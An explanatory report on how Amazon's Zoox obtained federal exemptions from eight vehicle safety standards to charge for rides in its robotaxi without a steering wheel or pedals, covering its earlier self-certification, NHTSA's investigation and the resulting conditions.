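# Why Zoox was first in the United States to charge for rides in a car without manual controls

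## US vehicle safety rules and cars without a steering wheel

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds and runs a driverless taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, exempted the taxi from parts of eight of them, allowing Zoox to use it commercially. Zoox set 10 August as the first day of paid rides in Las Vegas, and by 24 August it was charging riders there, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon's Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Tesla followed on 3 September, when it put the Cybercab, its own car without a wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas.

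Zoox was the first company in the United States to charge passengers for rides on public roads in a vehicle without manual controls (the steering wheel, pedals and other parts that a person on board uses to drive). Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, already sold driverless rides in several cities, as Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) noted, but its cars keep their controls. It would be wrong to call Zoox the first with a purpose-built robotaxi, since Smart Cities Dive dates Waymo's first purpose-built vehicles to June 2026.

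Small driverless shuttles ran on American roads long before Zoox opened to the public, and they are the most likely exception to the claim that Zoox was first to charge for rides. From 2016 through 2025 NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Those exemptions were for research and demonstration, and the agency describes the program as one for vehicles "not engaged in commercial deployments". The notice does not list the projects, so a shuttle may have collected a fare somewhere, but that would have departed from the purpose of its exemption. Nuro, a maker of delivery robots, received an exemption in 2020 for a vehicle without manual controls, but it carried goods and no people. This is why *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the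 law firm Baker Donelson, calls the Zoox grant the first of its type for a "passenger carrying vehicle" without manual controls.

### Standards written around a driver

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are numbered rules, each on one part of a vehicle or one aspect of its performance. No. 135 covers the brakes of light vehicles, No. 111 covers the view to the rear, and No. 208 covers the protection of occupants in a crash. The U.S. Code section *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* forbids anyone to manufacture for sale, sell, import or introduce into interstate commerce a vehicle that fails an applicable standard or lacks a certification. Because the ban covers more than sales, Zoox needed NHTSA's permission to deploy its vehicles even though it keeps them and sells rides.

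In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior federal approval, whereas European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. NHTSA writes the requirements, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets them, and the agency investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA calls an investigation into how a manufacturer certified a vehicle an audit query. Self-certification is quick and simple for an ordinary car, but when a car is unusual, the first legal judgment about whether it complies falls to the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from a favorable answer.

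NHTSA wrote many of the standards decades ago, when every car had a driver. Some require parts that only a driver would use. No. 135 requires a service brake pedal, which Zoox's vehicle lacks because no human will ever operate it. NHTSA gave that example in the Federal Register (2026) when it invited comments on Zoox's application. Nos. 103 and 104 cover wipers, washers and defrosters, which exist so that a person can see through the windshield. Other rules mention the driver only to specify a location. For example, No. 110 has manufacturers put the tire and loading placard on the driver's side, which a car without a driver does not have. NHTSA paid for years of research into such obstacles, and the fourth and last volume, published in December 2025, covered 23 standards. The agency has since proposed changes to several of them, but the existing text stays in force until those changes are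 final.

None of these standards measures how well the software drives. NHTSA did not begin the rulemaking meant to produce performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, until March 2026. A car with an excellent ADS but no brake pedal therefore conflicts with No. 135, while a car with a steering wheel that nobody will touch can satisfy the federal standards however badly its ADS drives.

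### What the 2022 rule had already changed

By then, NHTSA had adapted the crashworthiness standards, which are numbered in the 200s, to cars without a driver's seat. It did so in *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), a rule that took effect on 26 September 2022. The old text relied on terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", including as reference points in the test procedures. For a car with no driving controls, the amended text requires that, wherever possible, the occupant of the left front seat get the crash protection that the standards already gave the front passenger. NHTSA estimated a saving of about $995 per vehicle, because the manufacturer could omit the steering controls and would spend only part of that money on better equipment for the left front seat.

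The 2022 rule did not legalize cars without a steering wheel, because it left the standards on brakes, mirrors, lamps and wipers unchanged. It also dealt only with forward-facing seats, since NHTSA wanted more research on rear-facing and "campfire" layouts. Zoox's passengers sit in two rows that face each other, so one row always travels backwards. Three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption (Nos. 201, 205 and 208) are crashworthiness standards, so Zoox still needed exemptions in the area the 2022 rule covered.

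NHTSA also stated that manufacturers must continue to apply the occupant-protection standards "even if manual steering controls are not installed in the vehicle." A company that omits the steering wheel therefore cannot use the absence of a driver to justify skipping crash protection. The 2022 rule did not settle whether the company could omit a mirror or a wiper for that reason.

### Three lawful ways to charge a fare

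The most cautious approach is to build or buy a car that meets every standard as written and add an automated driving system (ADS). Waymo did this, and it opened rides without a human driver to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. Because its cars keep their steering wheel and pedals, Waymo did not need the kind of federal approval Zoox had to seek, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Tesla took the same approach with its first robotaxi service, which began in Austin in June 2025 with about ten cars, $4.20 rides and human monitors in the front seat, according to The Daily Star's *Tesla launches robotaxi service in Texas*. Tesla began offering some rides without the monitors in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported.

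Keeping the controls adds expense and takes up cabin space. An unused driver's seat also poses a small hazard to children, because manufacturers have tuned its steering column and air bag for adults. While drafting the 2022 rule, NHTSA considered requiring a system to prevent self-driving cars from moving with a child in that seat, but set the idea aside until it knew more about the risk.

A manufacturer can instead leave out the controls and certify that the car meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The company may conclude that a rule about a driver's mirror, for example, does not apply to a car that nobody drives. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and NHTSA opened an audit query on the day the cars entered service. The document opening the query, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), lists among the issues how far Tesla relied on findings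 that certain standards are "inapplicable". Zoox had also certified its vehicle, in July 2022, and NHTSA reported multiple apparent noncompliances in December 2024, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*.

A company that certifies its own cars doesn't have to file an application, wait for public comment, or accept a fleet cap or an expiry date. But it learns whether it has read the law correctly only after it has built the cars, and perhaps after it has sold thousands of rides in them.

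That reading has some support. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that terms like "steering wheel" are "not meaningful" for a vehicle without one, and a wiper does nothing for safety if nobody needs to see through the windshield to drive. But in March 2026 the agency proposed to except cars without manual controls from the wiper and defroster standards, and they would not need an exception if those standards already didn't apply to them. Tesla's side can answer that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to settle a doubt. NHTSA described one of its 2022 amendments, which removed vehicles that carry only goods from two windshield standards, as making the position clear. So the argument probably has to be made standard by standard, and it looks stronger for a rule that refers to a driver's view than for one that explicitly requires a pedal.

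### Asking for an exemption

The remaining option is to concede that the car does not comply and ask NHTSA for an exemption. The industry calls this a "Part 555 exemption", after the part of the federal transportation regulations that covers it. The U.S. Code gives four grounds on which NHTSA may grant one, and the limits depend on the ground.

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Limit on numbers | Longest term |
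|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause it substantial hardship, although it has tried in good faith to comply | Total production of no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year | 3 years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would ease development or field evaluation of a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
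| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would ease development or field evaluation without unreasonably lowering safety | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |
| Overall safety | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption | 2,500 vehicles sold in the US in any 12 months | 2 years |

In addition to confirming one of these grounds, NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act, the 1966 law behind the standards. It must announce the application, take public comments and publish its reasons if it grants the request. The manufacturer must attach to each exempted vehicle a permanent label identifying the standards the vehicle does not meet. To renew an exemption, the manufacturer must file a new application that passes the same tests.

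Zoox relied on the overall safety ground, which suits a robotaxi because it compares whole vehicles. The applicant can weigh the lack of a mirror against what its sensors detect. The hardship ground allows a longer term and has no 2,500-vehicle cap, but it requires a complete financial statement, and a subsidiary of Amazon would find hardship difficult to show. The statute also refers to "selling" a vehicle, and Zoox sells none, so NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* uses the phrase "selling, or otherwise commercially deploying".

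The exemption route is slow and keeps a company small. Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 and waited a little over eleven months. The exemption permits up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, or 5,000 in total. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Zoox is cleared to charge for the robotaxi rides*, the Zoox factory in Hayward, California, has room to eventually build 10,000 a year, so the annual cap is a quarter of what the company hopes to make there. Zoox had a fleet of 105 at the time of the grant, far below the cap.

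NHTSA has tried to make the exemption process faster. It used to attach conditions to exemptions only rarely, and those conditions were fixed for the life of the vehicle. Fixed conditions suit an automated driving system poorly, because its software may change greatly during the exemption. Since June 2025, NHTSA has been willing to put the conditions on how and where exempted vehicles may operate in a separate document, the Operational Authorization. The agency can widen the authorization as the technology improves, or narrow or withdraw it. The manufacturer may begin commercial service as soon as it has the exemption and the first authorization, and NHTSA does not have to predict what the vehicle might be able to do two years later.

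NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes an interim rule, issued on the day of the Zoox grant, that lets the agency extend an exemption to vehicles a company built before receiving the exemption. Previously, the cars an applicant had used to prove its design could not have qualified.

### Why Zoox could carry people but not charge them

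Zoox gave the public free rides for almost a year before it could charge for them. A demonstration exemption, granted under a different section of the law, allowed the free rides. That section lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for seven purposes: research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, and display. It does not cap the number of vehicles, limit how long an exemption can last, or require NHTSA to invite public comment. NHTSA usually asks the applicant some questions and then replies with a letter that sets the terms.

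The process is informal, but the vehicle has to serve one of the seven purposes. NHTSA's letter to Zoox described the plan as one to learn from early riders and to "demonstrate a ride-hail service". To a passenger on the Las Vegas Strip, this demonstration looked much like a taxi service, except that Zoox's terms barred it from charging a fare. When the company opened to the public in September 2025 with about 50 vehicles, Fortune (2025) reported that rides would be free because Zoox did not yet have approval to charge.

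Until April 2025, NHTSA's regulations allowed demonstration exemptions only for imported vehicles, so a company that built its prototypes in California could not use the program. NHTSA later acknowledged that the restriction had unintentionally favored foreign production. It opened the program to domestic vehicles on 24 April 2025 and announced the first exemption for one, granted to Zoox, on 6 August.

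Older carmakers have another option for testing. A law Congress passed in December 2015 lets a manufacturer put noncompliant vehicles on the road solely to test or evaluate them, if it agrees not to sell them afterwards and had already distributed certified vehicles in the United States before the law passed. Tesla had been selling certified cars for years by then, but Zoox had not sold any.

### What the states decide

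A federal exemption from NHTSA allows the vehicle on the market, but each state decides who may operate it there without a driver and whether the operator may charge passengers. After NHTSA granted the exemption, Zoox still had to meet Nevada's requirements before it could charge for rides in Las Vegas. In California, it still needed driverless deployment permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. Zoox could therefore charge for rides in one state but not the other under the same exemption.

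Tesla launched its first paid rides in Texas while the state was introducing a permit for driverless operation. By the time the Cybercab arrived, Tesla had Texas authorization to run 314 vehicles without a driver, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*. That authorization does not affect whether the Cybercab meets the federal standards, and a state can allow a car on its roads while NHTSA is still examining the certification.

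Because of its exemption, Zoox alone is subject to federal limits on how its vehicles operate. Its Operational Authorization keeps them off roads with a posted limit above 45 mph and out of heavy rain and snow. Such restrictions would normally be left to the state or the company. Waymo and Tesla have no exemption, so they have no comparable federal document to follow.

The table sets out the dates for the three companies.

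| Date | Company | Milestone | Manual controls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo | Opens rides without a human driver to the public around Phoenix | Yes |
| July 2022 | Zoox | Certifies its own vehicle as compliant | No |
| December 2024 | Zoox | NHTSA reports apparent noncompliances | No |
| June 2025 | Tesla | Starts paid rides in Austin with human monitors | Yes |
| 6 August 2025 | Zoox | NHTSA announces its demonstration exemption | No |
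| 22 August 2025 | Zoox | Applies for a Part 555 exemption | No |
| 10 September 2025 | Zoox | Announces free public rides in Las Vegas | No |
| 22 January 2026 | Tesla | Begins some Austin rides without monitors | Yes |
| June 2026 | Waymo | Launches its first purpose-built robotaxis | Yes |
| 30 July 2026 | Zoox | NHTSA announces its Part 555 exemption | No |
| 10 August 2026 | Zoox | Date set for the first paid rides in Las Vegas | No |
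| 3 September 2026 | Tesla | Puts the Cybercab into commercial service in Austin; NHTSA opens an audit query | No |

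## Zoox's attempt to certify its own vehicle, 2022 to 2025

On 30 June 2022 Zoox attached a label to its robotaxi declaring that it met every applicable FMVSS, and it announced the certification in July. Companies with similar designs had generally asked NHTSA for an exemption. Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Reuters in an interview carried by GDN Online that Zoox had spent extra time and money on a vehicle that needed no exemption, which "lets us control our own destiny" and deploy at scale. An exemption would have capped the number of vehicles and expired after a few years. Levinson acknowledged that certification was more demanding because it made Zoox liable for the vehicle's safety.

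Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had applied earlier that year for an exemption for its own car without a steering wheel. A person close to Cruise told Reuters that the company thought applying was more responsible, since an application gives regulators a clearer view of the technology.

### NHTSA's twenty questions

On 6 September 2022 NHTSA sent Zoox a special order, a legal demand for information that the company had to answer under oath. *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* contained 20 questions, and Zoox could be fined up to $24,423 a day if it failed to answer them fully and truthfully.

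Some of NHTSA's questions were about how the wording of the regulations applied to the robotaxi. Federal rules define a driver as the occupant who sits directly behind the steering controls, so NHTSA asked whether the robotaxi had a driver and, if so, who or what it was. It asked whether Zoox thought any standard did not apply because the vehicle had no human driver, or no equipment for one, and whether the certification depended on that view. Because the vehicle travels in either direction, NHTSA also asked how Zoox had decided which end was the front. On No. 108, the lighting standard, it asked whether the turn signal canceled itself when the steering wheel turned.

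Federal safety standard No. 104 requires every vehicle to have power-driven windshield wipers. NHTSA asked Zoox for a photograph of its vehicle's wipers and quoted a Zoox tweet saying that rain on the windshield was a problem for cars and that "Zoox isn't a car". Two months later, Zoox told the agency it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car.

NHTSA wrote in a December 2020 notice that the manufacturer of a vehicle without a brake pedal could not certify to the paragraph of No. 135 that requires one. Zoox disagreed in a public comment the next month. NHTSA also wrote in its 2022 occupant-protection rule that a vehicle driven only by an ADS would probably need further changes to the standards, or an exemption. Zoox certified its vehicle about 17 months after its comment, when NHTSA had still not changed its position on the pedal.

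### Zoox's reading of the standards

In its reply of 7 November, Zoox (2022) explained its legal reasoning for the label. Most of the answers on individual standards are redacted in the public copy, but the general argument is intact.

Zoox started from the Safety Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for vehicle performance. When NHTSA writes a standard, it must consider whether it is reasonable for the type of vehicle. Zoox concluded that every requirement must serve an identified safety need and that the standards should not dictate a design. Where a provision seemed to require particular hardware or a manual control, the company looked at why NHTSA had written it and whether that purpose made sense for an autonomous vehicle. By this reasoning, the purpose of a mirror is to let a driver see behind the car, and a vehicle whose cameras, radar and lidar cover all 360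 degrees already meets that need.

NHTSA had sometimes interpreted its own rules by their purpose, and Zoox cited the letters in which it did so. In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted in a way that conflicted with the literal text of Standard No. 102. It applied the standard according to its purpose and said it would update the wording later. In 2016 it accepted that a vehicle could apply its own service brake under Standard No. 114, although the text refers to the brake being "depressed". The 2016 letter probably helps Zoox most, because it accepts braking without a driver's foot on the pedal.

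The other half of the argument concerned testing. A manufacturer may rely on a different test, a computer simulation or an engineering analysis instead of NHTSA's test procedures, provided it takes reasonable care. Zoox said its task was simpler than NHTSA's because the agency had to deal with many kinds of autonomous vehicle and business, while Zoox had one vehicle model with one use. Its engineers could design that model to meet the performance requirements of the existing standards. Zoox would also keep every vehicle it built, so it could fix any problem across the fleet itself.

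Zoox reported that it had assessed its vehicle against 20 standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and against four more with minor adjustments to the procedures. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of the test unchanged. In a braking test, this presumably meant that a computer applied the brakes instead of a test driver pressing the pedal. Zoox hired many of the outside laboratories that NHTSA uses.

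This argument works well for test requirements but is much weaker for equipment requirements. If No. 135 only required a car to stop within a certain distance, Zoox could have had software apply the brakes and measured the result. But No. 135 also requires a pedal, and no test result can make up for a missing one. NHTSA's 2020 notice had likewise let a manufacturer certify a vehicle on which the agency could not run the exact test, but not one that lacked required equipment. Zoox quoted the notice several times in its letter to support its position, once from the same page that NHTSA had cited against it.

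The letters from 1999 and 2016 were also limited as precedents because NHTSA had interpreted the standards in both cases, whereas Zoox interpreted them itself and then certified its vehicle. Zoox had told the agency of this plan in the spring of 2022 and had invited officials to visit, but it did not wait for the agency to agree. Tesla later took a similar legal position with the Cybercab.

### The investigation and the inspection report

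Zoox's answers did not satisfy NHTSA, which opened audit query AQ23001 on 3 March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the summary that opened the case, the agency wanted to know how far the certification depended on test procedures Zoox had developed "unilaterally" or on decisions that certain standards did not apply.

The investigation did not take the robotaxi off the road. Zoox had just begun driving it on public streets in California under a state permit, and InsideEVs' *Feds Reviewing Self-Certified Zoox Robotaxi After Public Road Debut* reported that Zoox had obtained the permit based on its own certification. The audit query covered one vehicle when it opened and 64 when it closed. Levinson was still defending the certification in the autumn of 2024. Gazetteer SF's *Zoox plans to deploy its robotaxis without a steering wheel* reported that he said at a technology conference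 that Zoox was the only company in the world to have built a robotaxi that complied with the federal standards.

That year three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas, using calipers, a ruler, a set of scales and masking tape. In December 2024 the agency sent Zoox a report listing "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained a copy from state regulators and described it in March 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the Post's article, under the title *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025).

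The article described five of the eight findings. All five match standards in the application for a commercial exemption that Zoox filed in August 2025. That application also covers eight standards, all listed in the Federal Register notice, so the two sets are very probably the same.

| Standard | What NHTSA asked in 2022 | What the inspectors reportedly found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | No specific question | No defogger |
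| No. 104, wiping and washing | Does the vehicle have power-driven wipers? | No wipers |
| No. 108, lamps | Does turning a steering wheel cancel the turn signal? | Not described |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Does it have mirrors and a rearview image? | No rearview mirrors |
| No. 135, brakes | How can it comply without a pedal? | No brake pedal |
| No. 201, interior impact | No specific question | Not described |
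| No. 205, glazing | No specific question | Wrong type of glass in the windshields |
| No. 208, crash protection | No specific question | Not described |

The missing steering wheel was not a violation, because NHTSA had amended the relevant standards in 2022. The agency had also asked about Standard No. 101, which requires certain controls and warning lights to be where a driver can reach or see them. Zoox's later application does not mention No. 101, perhaps because a rule about where a control goes has no effect on a vehicle without that control. If so, Zoox's reading may have been right for at least one standard.

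Zoox told the Post that its talks with NHTSA were about mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake pedal, which make sense only for a human driver. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, agreed that the findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and noted that they had no bearing on how well it drove. But Zoox's list left out the glass, and its argument about drivers does not apply to that finding, because passengers need the right glass in a crash whether or not anyone is driving. Michael Brooks, who directs the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety, called it "a big screwup" and wondered what other faults only a crash test would reveal.

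The findings also put Zoox's state permits at risk. California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, and Wansley could not see how California's Department of Motor Vehicles could let Zoox keep testing without a federal exemption. The department replied that the federal review was still in progress, and Nevada took no action. On 19 December 2024, in the same month as the inspection report, Zoox had told California's Public Utilities Commission that the robotaxi was "certified to all applicable" federal standards. Zoox (2025) quoted that statement in a letter to the commission in August 2025, after the federal settlement.

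### The settlement of August 2025

A finding of apparent noncompliance can lead to a recall, and a vehicle designed without a pedal or mirrors could not easily be repaired. Understanding AI's *Amazon's self-driving unit just hit a major setback* described three ways the Trump administration could rescue the company. NHTSA could rewrite the standards, which might take years, or exempt Zoox, or declare that the vehicle complied.

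Zoox would have preferred NHTSA to interpret its existing rules rather than grant an exemption. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114*, dated 5 June 2025, argued that an interpretation could clear up any ambiguity, but acknowledged that the agency regarded an exemption as the only solution. Even under an administration eager to promote driverless cars, NHTSA would not adopt Zoox's reading. The company still maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter".

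On 4 August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption and therefore closed the audit query, without a final ruling on the apparent noncompliances. Its closing summary, the *ODI Resume* (2025), called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for having certified its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption.

The exemption came with 28 conditions. Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met the federal standards, and to post notices inside and outside each vehicle saying it was exempt. NHTSA limited the exemption to a list of individual vehicles, so Zoox had to ask again before adding another, even one of the same model. The exemption did not cover certain vehicles from the 2023 model year, and Zoox withdrew those from public roads.

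Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied further data and met with NHTSA. The vehicles could use only approved roads with posted limits of up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City, California, and 45 mph in the county that includes Las Vegas. They could not drive in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or wind above 25 mph. Whenever they were running, a trained employee had to be on duty at a remote center, ready to stop any of them. To change its routes or operating conditions, Zoox had to ask NHTSA and allow 45 days for a reply.

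The agency also required Zoox to report any crash or injury within one business day. Each month Zoox had to list all unplanned disengagements of the ADS, unplanned interventions by remote assistants, losses of connection longer than 15 seconds and instances of very hard braking, along with the miles each vehicle had driven.

### Passengers without fares

NHTSA permitted the vehicles to carry the public because that was the purpose of the demonstration. But one condition barred them from providing transportation in exchange for "revenue-generating fares". It also ruled out indirect charges, such as a subscription for deliveries or a fee included in the price of delivered goods.

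The statute does not mention fares, as Zoox noted in a footnote to its request. Zoox cited a 1995 letter in which NHTSA had waived a ban on leasing an exempted vehicle, and a January 2025 proposal in which the agency accepted that some commercial activity might be compatible with an exemption. But Zoox did not argue for the right to charge, and it offered to take no revenue from fares paid through its app. NHTSA therefore chose to impose the ban on fares, and Zoox had largely volunteered for it.

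Federal law would not have barred Zoox from charging fares if its vehicle had complied with the standards. When Zoox gave up its claim to comply in return for a secure right to keep driving, it lost its only legal basis for charging passengers immediately. It then needed a Part 555 exemption to charge, and it applied for one on 22 August, 18 days after the settlement. NHTSA made the exemption effective on 31 July 2026, four days before the permission in the demonstration letter was due to expire. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox just won the first US OK to charge for rides* noted that Zoox's free rides covered parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco by then.

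### How much time the detour cost

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption just over three years after it certified the vehicle. If it had applied in July 2022 and waited the same eleven months, it could have had its exemption by the middle of 2023. The delay looks avoidable, since NHTSA had already explained why a vehicle without a pedal could not meet No. 135.

Cruise's experience suggests that an early application would have gone less smoothly. Cruise applied in 2022 and said in September 2023 that approval was days away, but it never came. General Motors halted the vehicle in July 2024, citing "the regulatory risk". As of March 2025, NHTSA had not granted a Part 555 exemption to any autonomous passenger vehicle.

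Zoox also had no service to sell in 2023. Its robotaxi had not yet driven on public roads when the company answered the special order in November 2022, and in late 2024 Zoox was preparing to offer San Francisco rides to its own employees only. Zoox opened the service to the public eleven months before it could charge. The attempt to certify its own vehicle probably cost Zoox closer to one year of fares than three, and those fares would have come from a small fleet.

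In exchange, the certification let Zoox test the robotaxi on real streets from early 2023, about two and a half years before the settlement. For most of that time, Zoox could not use either the demonstration program or the 2015 law on testing. Without the certification, it would have had to rely mainly on its modified Toyota Highlanders, in which it could test the software but not the robotaxi's four-wheel steering or its ability to drive in either direction.

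According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox had 3 million miles of driving data by August 2026 and said this gave it "quite a high confidence" in its safety predictions. Axios cautioned that the safety case reflected Zoox's own methods and assumptions. Some of those miles date from the year after the settlement, when Zoox was driving under an exemption and no longer needed the certification.

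There is less evidence that the certification helped Zoox build a working relationship with NHTSA. The two were in frequent contact. After a motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test car in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, the company discussed the crash with the agency within two days, according to Zoox's *Chronology* of the events behind a later recall. NHTSA connected Zoox's vehicles to four such collisions, and Zoox changed its software to stop the vehicles from braking too hard. The law firm Husch Blackwell wrote in *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) that Zoox's recalls and software updates had met the agency's expectations. But the car in the Las Vegas crash was a converted conventional vehicle, so Zoox would have had to deal with NHTSA about it even if it had never certified the robotaxi.

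The certification caused mistrust. Phil Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". Zoox and NHTSA began cooperating regularly on the robotaxi under the demonstration exemption, which required monthly reports. Eleven were due before NHTSA granted the commercial exemption. From April 2025, any American manufacturer could have asked for a similar arrangement without certifying its vehicle first.

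## The exemption NHTSA granted Zoox in July 2026

On 22 August 2025 Zoox asked NHTSA for the largest exemption available on the overall safety ground, 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), which NHTSA published on 25 September, announced the application. NHTSA then asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle's design, its automated driving system and its operations. Zoox's answers are dated 15 January 2026. On 28 January Zoox added an owner's manual, a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders.

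On 11 March 2026, NHTSA published *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* in the Federal Register and asked for public comments by 10 April. It received 120. The agency approved the exemption on 29 July, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). It announced the decision the next day. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 through 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA took 201 days to request public comments, the comment period lasted 30 days, and the decision took another 111. More than half of the wait came before the public could comment, while Zoox was still supplying documents.

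NHTSA accepted that Zoox's vehicle was at least as safe overall as a fully compliant one. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". He treated the vehicle's equipment and its driving as separate questions, and critics of the exemption object to that separation.

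### The eight standards

NHTSA waived only parts of each of the eight standards. The vehicle, which the agency calls the "Zoox sedan", must still meet the rest of those standards and every other standard that applies to a passenger car.

| Standard | What it requires | What the Zoox vehicle lacks | What Zoox has instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 103, defrosting and defogging | A system that clears ice and mist from the windshield | A defogger | Sensors that do the seeing in place of a driver |
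| No. 104, wiping and washing | Power-driven wipers and a washer | Wipers | The same sensors, and a ban on driving in heavy rain and snow |
| No. 108, lamps | Lamps of set types, with some controls for the driver, such as a turn signal that the steering wheel cancels | Probably the driver's lamp controls | Lamps that the ADS switches |
| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors, and a rear camera image for the driver | Mirrors | Cameras, radar and lidar covering 360 degrees |
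| No. 135, brakes | A foot control for the service brakes, and maximum stopping distances | A brake pedal | Brakes that the ADS applies electronically |
| No. 201, interior impact | Surfaces that cushion a head in a crash, including padded sun visors | Probably sun visors | No driver who needs shade to see the road |
| No. 205, glazing | Approved types of glass for each window | The required type of glass in the windshields | Another type of glass |
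| No. 208, crash protection | Seat belts, air bags and air bag warnings | Probably the standard warning labels | Probably an air bag label of its own |

The entries marked "probably" are based on NHTSA's plans for changing the rules and on Zoox's filings. NHTSA intends to revise the requirements for "sun visors and warning labels (201/208)". Standard No. 201 requires a padded visor at each outer front seat, and No. 208 requires an air bag warning on that visor, so a vehicle without visors would not meet either requirement. Zoox's January filing included an air bag label, which is consistent with an exemption limited to visors and labels. If the exemption from these two standards is that limited, it affects crash protection much less than their titles suggest, because the belts, air bags and crash tests would stay the same.

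The vehicle uses sensors in place of wipers and mirrors, but water and dirt can cover a camera lens as easily as a windshield. The weather limit in the Operational Authorization therefore partly makes up for the missing wipers. The case for leaving them out thus depends on how Zoox runs its service, since Zoox must take the vehicle off the road before the rain gets too heavy.

The exemption for the glass is harder to justify. Without a human driver, the windshield no longer has to be clear enough to drive through, but it still has to behave safely when something or someone strikes it. NHTSA could accept a shortfall in one part if the vehicle did better elsewhere, but an outsider can hardly check that judgment without seeing which shortfalls and improvements the agency weighed against each other.

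### Braking without a pedal

Standard No. 135 applies to the Zoox vehicle as a passenger car. The vehicle's gross weight rating is 3,000 kg, according to Zoox's request for the demonstration exemption. The standard requires a foot control for the service brakes, which slow a car in normal use. It also limits how far the car may travel after someone presses that control.

In the main test, a driver takes the car to 100 km/h (62 mph) with the brakes cold and presses the pedal with a force of between 65 and 500 newtons. The upper figure is roughly the weight of a 50 kg load. The car must stop within 70 meters. For a car that cannot reach 100 km/h, the standard gives the limit as a formula, where V is the speed in km/h and S is the distance in meters:

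S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

The first term allows for about a third of a second of travel at full speed while the brakes take hold. The second term corresponds to a steady deceleration of about 6.4 meters per second squared, or two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. Zoox's vehicle can reach 75 mph, so the ordinary 70-meter limit applies. At 45 mph, the highest posted limit on the roads it may use, the formula gives about 39 meters.

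A conventional brake pedal controls how hard the brakes work, and in most cars the driver's leg also supplies some of the force. In a vehicle without a pedal, the automated driving system (ADS) sets the rate of braking and sends the brakes an electronic command. Powered actuators supply all the force. An engineer can test the brakes by sending the command for a full stop at 100 km/h and measuring the stopping distance. The load, the track and the 70-meter limit can be the same as in the test for cars with pedals.

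There is no obvious reason why a car without manual controls should stop badly. Zoox told NHTSA in 2022 that independent braking and active suspension gave its vehicle better grip and weight distribution, and so "shorter stopping distances". The agency seems to have accepted this, since Morrison said the vehicle's systems exceed the performance requirements. Stopping after a brake failure is a harder test of the design than normal braking.

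The limit on pedal force protects drivers of ordinary strength. If the power assistance or one of the brake circuits fails, No. 135 still requires the car to stop from 100 km/h within 168 meters, with no more than 500 newtons of force on the pedal. Conventional cars rely on the driver's leg as part of the backup system, but Zoox's vehicle has no brake pedal, so it needs a second source of power for the brakes and a second path for the braking command.

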